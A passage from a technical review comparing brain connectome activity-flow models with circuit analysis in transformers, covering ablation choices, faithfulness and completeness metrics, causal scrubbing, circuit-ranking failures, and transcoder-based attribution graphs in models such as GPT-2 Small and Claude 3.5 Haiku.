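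Other claims held up under every comparison. In a model of the fly's sense of direction, the real wiring could hold a direction in memory with 42% of the 400 parameter sets tested. When Liu rewired the whole circuit at random, it could not do so with any of them. This is much stronger evidence that the wiring matters, because the result does not depend on one favourable choice of parameters.

### Signals that the wiring does not show

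All these models assume that neurons influence one another only through the mapped connections. Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested that assumption in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023) by stimulating neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light while recording the others. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. This influence, called effective connectivity, can pass through other neurons.

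The researchers then simulated the same experiment over the worm's connectome. They used synapse counts as connection strengths, inferred the signs from gene activity, and made standard assumptions about timing. Pairs of neurons with large simulated responses tended to have larger real ones. Across all pairs, however, R² was below 0, even though they rescaled the simulated responses to fit the measured ones as well as possible.

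Wrong connection strengths and signs could have caused the poor match, so the team fitted both to the measured responses, allowing only connections in the map. The match improved but remained poor, even though the model was tested on the same data used to fit it. Simplified equations may explain part of the failure. But even without a simulation, the stimulation data contradict a simple reading of the map, because in many pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse, stimulating one had no detectable effect on the other.

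Some influences also had no plausible route through the wiring. When the researchers stimulated RID, a neuron with few and weak outgoing synapses, three types of neuron responded strongly. The shortest wired routes to them took two or three steps and relied on single synapses that appeared in only one of four mapped worms. Neurons can also release neuropeptides, chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to other neurons. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, the responses were weaker or absent. A search of all the measured pairs of neurons found 53 with an influence that was present in normal worms but absent in the mutants.

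The measured influences also predicted spontaneous activity better than the connectome did. Randi and colleagues recorded spontaneous activity in other worms and tried to predict which neurons' activity would correlate. Synapse counts alone did badly, a simulation over the connectome did somewhat better, and a simulation built from the measured responses did best. The last simulation became much more accurate when the researchers drove it through the set of six neurons that gave the best match.

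The worm's connectome is still useful for prediction when researchers combine it with recordings. In *Connectome-Constrained Latent Variable Models of Whole-Brain Neural Activity*, Mi, Xu and colleagues (2022) fitted a simulation of the worm's nervous system to recordings of some neurons and used it to predict the activity of others, which they had withheld. Its predictions were significantly better than those of models without the connectome. Another worm model, from *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025), reproduces the worm's seemingly random switching between forward and backward movement. Some of its parameters come from whole-brain recordings, so its resemblance to recorded activity is a less independent test than the one Lappalainen and colleagues ran.

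A transformer has no equivalent of neuropeptides, because its components influence each other only through operations that researchers can inspect. The closest parallel is a route that contributes to the behaviour but is missing from the circuit explanation.

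## Running a circuit with the rest of the model replaced

To find out whether a circuit explanation has left out an important route, researchers usually run the circuit on its own. A transformer cannot run with signals simply missing, because each component expects input from many others. The researchers therefore supply substitutes:

1. They choose the connections that belong to the circuit.
2. They run the model on a prompt. Every component computes as usual, but they replace each signal that arrives over a connection outside the circuit.
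3. They compare the output with that of the intact model on the same prompt.

If the outputs match, the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, at least with those substitutes. A coarser version replaces the whole output of each head outside the circuit rather than individual connections.

### What the indirect object circuit claims

The standard example is the circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small that performs indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) describe in *Interpretability in the Wild* how the heads pass information to one another.

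At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction heads provide the same information through a different mechanism. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Negative name movers make the model less likely to output the name they attend to, and backup name movers mostly take over only when the ordinary ones are disabled.

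The researchers tested some of these roles separately. For example, they worked out what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring next tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Zero ablation replaces a signal with zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of prompts, and resampling ablation replaces it with its value on another prompt. Suppose a connection outside the circuit carries a signal of either 8 or 12, and the component receiving it works properly only for inputs in that range. Zero ablation may break the component even if the difference between 8 and 12 is irrelevant to the behaviour. Mean ablation supplies 10, which is closer but never occurs in the intact model. Resampling supplies an 8 or 12 that the intact model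 does produce, but on a different prompt.

For the indirect object task, the substitute activations come from sentences that have the same grammar but use three different names instead of repeating one, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". Mean and resampling ablation therefore remove the information about which name to output but keep the information that a name should come next, whereas zero ablation removes both.

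Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. They demonstrate this with a tiny transformer built to calculate what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections supplies only the position of each character, which is the same for every prompt. Resampling replaces this signal with an identical one, so the circuit needs to include the connection only under zero ablation, which removes the signal. Earlier researchers had tested three search methods by comparing the circuits they found using resampling with a "correct" circuit defined by zero ablation, and the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, all three methods found the correct circuit.

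### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A language model gives every next token a score, called a logit, which it converts into a probability. Wang and colleagues measure performance by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. F(M) is the average difference for the full model, M, and F(C) is the average when everything outside the circuit, C, is ablated. GPT-2 Small has an F(M) of 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

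Faithfulness requires the two averages to be close:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

For the indirect object circuit, the gap is 0.46, so the circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. The researchers mean-ablated whole heads and left all the MLPs in place, so the score tests which heads the model needs, but not whether those heads can do the task without the MLPs.

A faithful circuit may still omit components that the model uses. Suppose heads A and B can each produce a logit difference of 3 alone, and using both gives no more than using one. A circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's logit difference falls to 0 while the model's stays at 3. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to remain similar after any such removal:

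incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|, which should be small for every set K of the circuit's components

The indirect object circuit has too many sets of components to test them all. Random sets, and sets of all the heads in one role, gave small gaps. But when Wang and colleagues built sets one component at a time to maximize the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of F(M). The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit does not capture.

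Minimality requires every component v to make a difference in at least one situation:

minimality score = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|, which should be large for some set K

In the example, a circuit with both A and B is minimal. Removing B alone has no effect, but removing it after A lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0. Every component of the indirect object circuit passed this test, although the smallest effects were about 1% of F(M). But *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* found that removing 20% of the connections from two other published circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

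Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit, but its incompleteness was easier to show. The gap may have been smaller because leaving out heads that push against the correct answer makes up for other omissions. A researcher who looked only at faithfulness would have preferred the less complete explanation.

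### One circuit, many scores

The 87% figure also depends on how the test is set up. Miller and colleagues repeated the test, varying whether they ablated heads or connections, whether they used mean or resampling ablation, and whether they treated a head as part of the circuit at every token or only at the tokens Wang and colleagues had specified. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating connections at the specified tokens, which best matches the original claim, gave a median well above 100%.

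A score above 100% means the circuit favors the correct name more strongly than the full model does. Such a circuit also fails to reproduce the model, sometimes by a large margin. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), one circuit's logit difference was 3.48 times the full model's.

Averages can hide such failures, because scores of 0% on one prompt and 200% on another average to a perfect 100%. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect object circuit's scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

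### Testing what each component represents

None of these scores depends on the roles an explanation assigns to the heads. Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests those roles as well.

Suppose that, according to the explanation, a head conveys only where the repeated name first appeared. Its output for the sentence about Mary and John should be interchangeable with its output for "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", because the repeated name is the second name in both. If the new sentence began "When Paul and Anna" instead, the repeated name would come first, so the outputs should not be interchangeable.

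Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on the duplicate token and induction heads. When they replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had a different repeated name in the same position, it had little effect. When they used outputs that signalled a different position, the logit difference fell almost as much as when they disrupted the S-inhibition heads directly. This supports the claim that these heads pass on the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself.

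Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) applies this idea to the whole explanation at once. The method works backwards from the output. It computes each component's activation from a random prompt that should give the component the same meaning, then repeats the process for that component's inputs, picking a new prompt for each. Components that are irrelevant under the explanation receive activations from any prompt. If the explanation is correct, the model should perform as well as before. Interchange interventions also swap activations between prompts, but they usually test whether the output changes as predicted.

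Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. Explanations of the model recovered between 72% and 88% of its performance. The most detailed one scored lowest, partly because a more specific explanation permits more replacements and so has more chances to fail.

The method also exposed a weak explanation of induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. If "A B" appeared earlier and the text reaches "A" again, they raise the score of "B". The simplest account recovered only 35% of performance in a two-layer model. When the researchers let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and added other routes for information, it recovered 86%.

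A high score still does not prove an explanation right. If two features always occur together in the prompts, causal scrubbing cannot show which one a component represents. It may also fail to detect that an explanation omits components that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, later wrote that its main contribution was negative. Shlegeris thinks that researchers have never produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and that those who study a model's internals should be judged by whether their techniques help with practical tasks. This standard would not settle whether an explanation is causally correct, since a technique can be useful without a correct explanation.

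### When the score favours the worse circuit

Researchers increasingly use algorithms to find candidate circuits, and rely on faithfulness to choose between them. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this method selects the right circuit. They compared only circuits of the same size, because a larger circuit would probably reproduce more of the model's behaviour.

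They used two measures on separate sets of 100 prompts. On the validation prompts, they measured faithfulness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the circuit gives every possible output the same probability as the full model and grows as the probabilities diverge. On the test prompts, they measured Q, the percentage of cases in which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For Q they always used resampling ablation, with substitutes from three other prompts in turn. A pair of circuits is misranked if

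Q(A) > Q(B), but faithfulness(B) > faithfulness(A)

The published indirect object circuit, which has 963 connections in this study, had a Q of 99%. Differences in method aside, this is compatible with the original figure of 87%, because a circuit can prefer "Mary" less strongly than the full model does and still choose it. The 99% covers a narrow range of sentences, since all the prompts had the names in the same order.

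The researchers first altered published circuits by replacing some of their connections with others from the model. For the indirect object circuit, replacing one connection left the average Q at about 99%. Replacing 48 lowered it to 95%, and replacing 193 lowered it to 66%, so Q responds to damage to the circuit.

They then compared the alternatives in pairs. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1812 to 18" with a later year, and Q was the percentage of valid answers. Faithfulness measured with resampling misranked 4.4% of pairs. Measured with zero ablation, it misranked 53.4%, and the circuit it ranked higher had a Q 26 percentage points lower on average. A score unrelated to Q would misrank about half the pairs, so faithfulness under zero ablation was no better than guessing on this task.

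The problem also affected circuits from four discovery algorithms. ACDC removes connections one at a time if doing so has little effect. EAP estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to small changes, and EAP-IG makes these estimates at several points between two prompts. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table shows how often faithfulness misranked two circuits from the same algorithm, across four tasks in trained language models:

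| Algorithm | Resampling | Mean | Zero | Average loss in Q, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 1.96 points |
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.82 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.87 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.10 points |

The losses in the last column are small. Changing one answer on the indirect object task changes Q by a third of a point, so some misrankings under resampling are probably due to chance. Among the edited circuits for the same four tasks, only 12% of misrankings under resampling involved a loss of five points or more, compared with 65% under zero ablation.

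Q and faithfulness also disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. Circuit A gives "Mary" 80%, and circuit B gives it 49%. A scores better on Q because it chooses the same name as the model. B scores much better on faithfulness because its probabilities are almost identical to the model's, and it is not obviously the worse imitation. However, measures based on logits and on the probability of the correct answer misranked pairs about as often as KL divergence, and all three sometimes ranked the circuit with the lower Q higher.

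Geng and colleagues attribute many of the misrankings to "context distortion", in which the components in the circuit receive unfamiliar inputs. A circuit may then score well because it tolerates the substitutes, not because it captures what the intact model does. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts and that differed in Q by at least half a point. They then replaced some of the substitutes with the signals that the intact model produces on the same prompt. This reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 in which the substitutes came from resampling. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of excluded connections, typically 17 connections into a single component.

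This shows that the substitutes can determine which circuit ranks higher. But the researchers tried up to 50 random sets of signals for each pair and counted the pair as repaired if any set corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. It would help to know how often the same procedure overturns correct rankings. If it overturns them almost as often as it repairs wrong ones, the result is better evidence that rankings are fragile than that the intact signals correct them.

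The researchers acknowledge the deeper limitation that they also measured Q under ablation. The Greater-Than result therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling disagree, but does not independently establish which is right. Any measurement of a circuit on its own has this limitation, because the missing inputs must have some value.

### Random circuits and different circuits

A faithful circuit might succeed only because it retains enough of the model. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, checked this with random circuits of the same size. Khadka trained an AI system to find circuits in GPT-2 Small and tested it on seven behaviours that it had not seen in training. The faithfulness score was

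f = 1 − KL ÷ KL with every connection cut

A perfect circuit scores 1 and an empty one scores 0. The circuits the system found scored between 0.83 and 1.00, while random circuits scored 0.00 for every behaviour. When Khadka ablated the found circuit and kept the rest of the model, the score was also close to 0, so the behaviours depended on the circuits.

The random circuits are a weak null model, like shuffled connections in activity flow studies. GPT-2 Small has roughly 32,000 connections at this level of detail, and a few hundred random ones are unlikely to form complete routes from the input to the output. Geng and colleagues' altered circuits are a stricter comparison because they keep part of the original circuit.

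Beating random circuits also doesn't show that a circuit is the only one that works. For the indirect object task, Khadka compared three ways of finding a circuit with a score of at least 0.9. ACDC needed 211 connections, Khadka's system used 1,123, and EAP-IG needed 1,000 or 1,500 depending on how it measured each connection's effect. The larger circuits may contain the smaller one along with connections that contribute little, but we can't tell from the score alone.

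It can also be hard to tell whether two circuits are the same. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary model and from one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.67, which corresponds to eight heads in common.

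However, many heads had the same number of connections, and the procedure had broken ties by head number, so it tended to choose the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, or less than one head in common. They also compared groups of connections, sorted by layer and type, and found an overlap of 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected by chance.

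Repeating the extraction on a single model gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly higher than the 0.75 to 0.77 for random circuits of the same size. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, how they broke ties, and how much overlap to expect by chance.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Training a model with fewer connections can make its circuits easier to identify. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

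The team gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. Ablating the circuits while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

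One circuit closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and its nodes are much smaller than attention heads. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head copies the type of mark to the end of the text.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and uses a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, because the extra text would dilute the average. The complete model made these mistakes, as did ordinary transformers of similar ability.

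This prediction is valuable because the researchers tested it on the intact model, so the result did not depend on which substitutes they chose. Wang and colleagues similarly predicted that if the indirect object circuit relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which GPT-2 Small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra sentence about John did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. The failure on long lists is less obvious, so it is better evidence for the proposed mechanism.

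Gao and colleagues regard mean ablation as an imperfect test and think full confidence will require some form of causal scrubbing. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and it is uncertain whether the method will work for more complex behaviour.

### Output scores and internal activity

Circuit tests usually score only the model's final output, while activity flow models are meant to match the activity of nodes inside the network. A model can produce the correct output with the wrong internal activity. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. Comparing each head's activation with its value in the intact model would have revealed the substitution.

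In other respects, the circuit test is harder. It uses the model's real weights, so it has no false connections from a statistical estimate. It also starts from the prompt, and each component works from what the earlier ones computed, so errors can accumulate. A standard activity flow model receives the measured activation of every source and computes only one step.

Those measured activations also prevent context distortion in activity flow models, since each source has the value it had in the intact network. Geng and colleagues did something similar when they restored signals from the intact model. But a restored signal can carry information that the circuit could not have computed. If a head outside the circuit has already identified "Mary", restoring its output gives the circuit the answer, which is the same problem as leakage in activity flow models. Replacing outside signals avoids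 this problem but may disrupt the circuit.

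## Simulating a language model through a replacement model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest counterpart in AI research to an activity flow model. The team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, built a replacement model, which imitates a language model using parts that are easier to interpret. They used it to calculate how activity flows from the words of a prompt to the answer.

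### Imitating the MLPs with features

MLPs are hard to trace because a feature is usually spread over many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, get around this with a transcoder, a second network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input:

feature activation = residual stream · encoder vector, or 0 if the product is below a threshold

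predicted MLP output = Σ feature activation × decoder vector

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results. The encoder vector therefore determines what a feature responds to, and the decoder vector determines what it adds to the stream. Training penalises both prediction errors and having many features active at once. The second penalty encourages each feature to represent a single concept.

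Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP at that layer and at each later layer. Language models often strengthen the same signal over several layers, and a cross-layer transcoder can represent this with one feature.

The team trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on each token, and an error of 21.7%.

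### A weighted sum for one prompt

Replacing every MLP with its transcoder does not make the model linear, because the attention heads still decide where to attend and the model still rescales the stream at each layer. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activity.
2. They replace each MLP with the transcoder's prediction plus an error term, which is the difference between the MLP's recorded output and that prediction.
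3. They freeze the attention patterns (how strongly each head attends to each position) and the rescaling factors at their recorded values.

The only nonlinearity left is the threshold that decides whether a feature is active. The input to a target feature t is now

input to t = Σ aₛ × wₛₜ, summed over every source s

The sources are features, token embeddings and error terms. When a source is a feature, aₛ is its activation. This is the activity flow equation with the threshold as the transfer function.

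The weights are calculated from the features' decoder and encoder vectors rather than estimated by regression. For example, if a source feature has the decoder vector (2, 0) and a target feature at the same position has the encoder vector (0.5, 1), the weight between them is (2 × 0.5) + (0 × 1) = 1, so a source activation of 3 produces a flow of 3. If the target is at a later position, attention has to carry the signal there. A head that attends to the source's position with a strength of 0.4 and copies the vector unchanged gives a weight of 0.4 and a flow of 1.2.

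The direction of each connection is therefore known, and a hidden common cause cannot create a false connection. But these connections are between parts of the replacement model, and the original model may work differently. Any weight that depends on attention applies only to the prompt that produced it.

An attribution graph shows all these flows, from the tokens through the features to the output. Even a short prompt can have millions of flows, so the researchers remove the nodes and connections that influence the output least. With their default settings, the graph has about a tenth as many nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour.

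### Why the match is exact

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly, but only on the prompt the researchers built it for. The error terms correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so this exact match is not evidence that the transcoder is accurate.

Suppose an MLP doubles its input. On one prompt the input is 3, so the output is 6. Transcoder A multiplies the input by 1.8 and predicts 5.4, so its error term is 0.6. Transcoder B has learned nothing and always predicts 0, so its error term is 6. Adding the error term to the prediction gives exactly 6 for both transcoders.

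The difference appears when the input changes to 1. The real MLP now gives 2. Transcoder A gives 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.4, which is close, but transcoder B still gives 6.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about a wider family of methods. If a method's contributions add up to the output by construction, it trivially passes any test of whether they add up. In an activity flow study, this would count as leakage, because the researchers calculate each error term from the MLP output that the model is supposed to generate and then include that term in the model's inputs.

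### Running the model without error terms

A real test leaves out the error terms and lets the replacement model compute everything from the prompt, including its attention patterns. Errors can then build up from layer to layer, as they can when a circuit runs on its own.

For the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder matched the original model's most likely next token on 50% of prompts. The figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, because the researchers avoided easy tokens by choosing prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%. Barez and colleagues caution that the result comes from a small model and short passages, and that no one has adequately tested such models on unfamiliar kinds of text.

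*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The difference between the two figures shows that agreement has to be measured again for each model and task. It doesn't measure how much replacement models have improved, because this study used 50 prompts for each stage of the tasks it investigated.

Another check is to measure how much of the graph's influence on the output comes from error terms, which Ameisen and colleagues do with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of error terms. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens.

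Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error term, and that the feature gets 80% of its input from the prompt and 20% from another error term. Completeness is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 because error terms enter at both steps. The scores were similar, at 0.80 and 0.61, for a real prompt that the model completed with "telephone". With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same (0.78), but the replacement score fell to 0.37.

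Error terms are a much bigger problem on other prompts. In one, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Error terms also matter in a related method that builds circuits from features of the residual stream. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the circuits researchers interpreted with this method had a faithfulness of only 0.21, and removing the error terms for the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

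### Predicting the effect of a change

A low share of error terms means that the features account for most of the activity, but possibly in the wrong way. As the example of the two transcoders suggests, finding out requires changing something.

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the activations of later features changed in the original model. They compared these changes with the direct and indirect influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features, ignoring whether each effect was an increase or a decrease. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings rather than amounts, was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features a change will affect most.

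Some of this agreement is probably built in. When the researchers change a feature, they hold the MLP outputs fixed across a range of layers and keep the attention patterns frozen throughout. Within that range, the direct effect on another feature depends on the same weights that the graph uses, so it has to match the prediction. The real test is whether the graph also predicts the indirect effects. Suppose the graph shows feature A exciting feature B, and B exciting feature C. If the researchers suppress A, the fall in B may be guaranteed, but C will fall only if the original model passes the change on.

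In a second experiment, the team made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, then compared the effects on each later layer. One layer on, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If that error is measured relative to the size of the real effect, a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least about 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error at this layer comes from the direction of the replacement model's effect rather than its size.

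The errors grew considerably over the following layers, and the predicted size of an effect could become badly wrong. The researchers suspect this is because the frozen rescaling factors no longer suit the changed activity. They froze attention in the original model too, so the experiment did not test effects that depend on changes in where the model attends.

Larger transcoders reconstructed the original model's activity more accurately, but they were, if anything, slightly worse at predicting the effects of changes. As with the brain maps in the study by Sanchez-Romero and colleagues, more accurate predictions of activity did not mean a more accurate causal model.

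### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

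The researchers labelled the active features by looking at other texts that activate them, and grouped features with related meanings. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features excite "Texas" features, and "capital" features excite "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups then both excite "say Austin" features. The graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

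They then changed the activity of each group in the original model:

| Change | Prediction from the graph | Result in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" fall, "say a capital" does not | Largely as predicted; the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" fall, "Texas" does not | Largely as predicted |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model no longer favours a capital | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
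| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The answer becomes "Sacramento" | "Sacramento" |

For the last test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model's answer changed to Sacramento. This test is the most convincing of the four because the procedure does not guarantee the output and the prediction is a specific word. If the "Texas" features had merely been active alongside the process that produces the answer, replacing them would not have produced the capital of California. The researchers also chose the labels and groups before they measured the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

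The experiment supports the claim that a "Texas" step contributes to the answer, but it doesn't show how much that step contributes compared with the shortcut. To change the output, the researchers often had to push features to a negative multiple of their original activation, although the graph suggests that setting them to zero would remove their contribution. Ameisen and colleagues think this is because the features capture only part of the mechanism. They also typically tried changes over several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect.

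In a joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, report that Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, also activates "Texas" features before "say Austin" features and has shortcuts. However, the published cases are the ones where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

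### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing the attention patterns makes the weights easy to calculate, but the graph then can't explain why a head attends where it does. Suppose a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model's induction heads found that word.

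The same is true of multiple-choice questions. When Haiku picks the correct date for the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that it copied the letter next to the right answer, but not how it identified that answer as right. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this makes their graphs "essentially useless". The indirect object circuit would have the same problem, because its S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend.

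The graphs also show only active features. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. That suppression may be essential to explaining why the model answers, but the suppressed features don't appear in the graph unless the researchers think to add them.

### The same output by a different route

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a replacement model could match the original's outputs even if its readable parts correspond to nothing in the original.

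Transcoders learn to match the output of every MLP, which is a stricter standard than matching only the final answer. Chris Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, which can reach the same result in many ways. Two that had the same contents in memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. But *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that a transcoder can still learn the wrong mechanism within a single step.

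The original network in this example takes a list of numbers and computes the absolute value of each one separately. Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, and it learned the correct mechanism. But when a small share of the training examples were copies of one list, three 1s followed by 0s, the transcoder added a feature that responded to that whole list. It did so because one active feature could then replace three.

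Suppose the feature is the only active one, its activation is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, and it adds this amount to each of the first three outputs. For the memorised list, the activation is 1, so these outputs are correctly 1, 1 and 1. If x₂ changes to 0.5, the original network outputs 1, 0.5 and 1, but the transcoder outputs 0.5 three times because its feature combines three numbers that the original network handles separately.

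Olah largely removed the false feature by also training the transcoder to match how the original's output responds to small changes in its input, which amounts to adding interventions to the training. Olah presents the result as preliminary and does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real language models, where each neuron helps represent many features.

Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a process with several steps as a sum of single steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* showed this in a small network with a known mechanism. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use to limit the number of active features partly explains why, because it depends on a feature's activation and the combined length of its decoder vectors. A feature with one decoder vector of length 1 has a combined length of 1, and a feature with two such vectors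 has a combined length of √2, or about 1.4. Two separate features would have a total of 2, so the penalty is lower when one feature writes to two layers.

On the Dallas prompt, for example, the original model could work out "Texas" in one layer and use it to find "Austin" in a later one, while a single "Dallas" feature in the transcoder writes "Texas" to the earlier layer and "Austin" to the later one. The outputs of both layers would be correct, but the graph would wrongly predict that suppressing "Texas" has no effect on "Austin".

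Haiku's graph did include the "Texas" step, and the swap with California confirmed that it matters. The shortcut is more doubtful, since this bias could have produced some of it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the general risk. When they gave the research model an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark, per-layer transcoders found a path through seven successive "Copenhagen" features, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in the first layer. This simplification is useful if the model is only repeating a signal, but misleading if the "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthen each other across layers, as they appear to in the per-layer graph.

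### Scoring the connections as well as the output

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) scores both the output of a circuit and the causal effects inside it. A vision transformer processes image patches instead of words. The residual replacement model describes the residual stream at each layer as a set of features and uses gradients to estimate how strongly each feature affects those in the next layer. To find a circuit, the researchers start with the last-layer features that matter most for the model's answer and work backwards, choosing the features with the strongest effects on those already selected.

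They measure faithfulness by how much of the model's preference for the correct answer the circuit recovers. To measure what they call causality, they ablate the circuit's features in one layer and calculate how much its features in later layers fall:

causality = average of (drop in activation ÷ original activation)

A feature that falls from 4 to 1, for example, contributes 75%. The researchers tested three vision models on 1,500 images and averaged each score over circuits of different sizes. They compared the results with random circuits:

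| Model | Faithfulness, random | Faithfulness, found | Causality, random | Causality, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 30.2% | 94.1% | 35.6% | 54.5% |
| DINOv2 | 27.5% | 85.1% | 33.9% | 54.8% |
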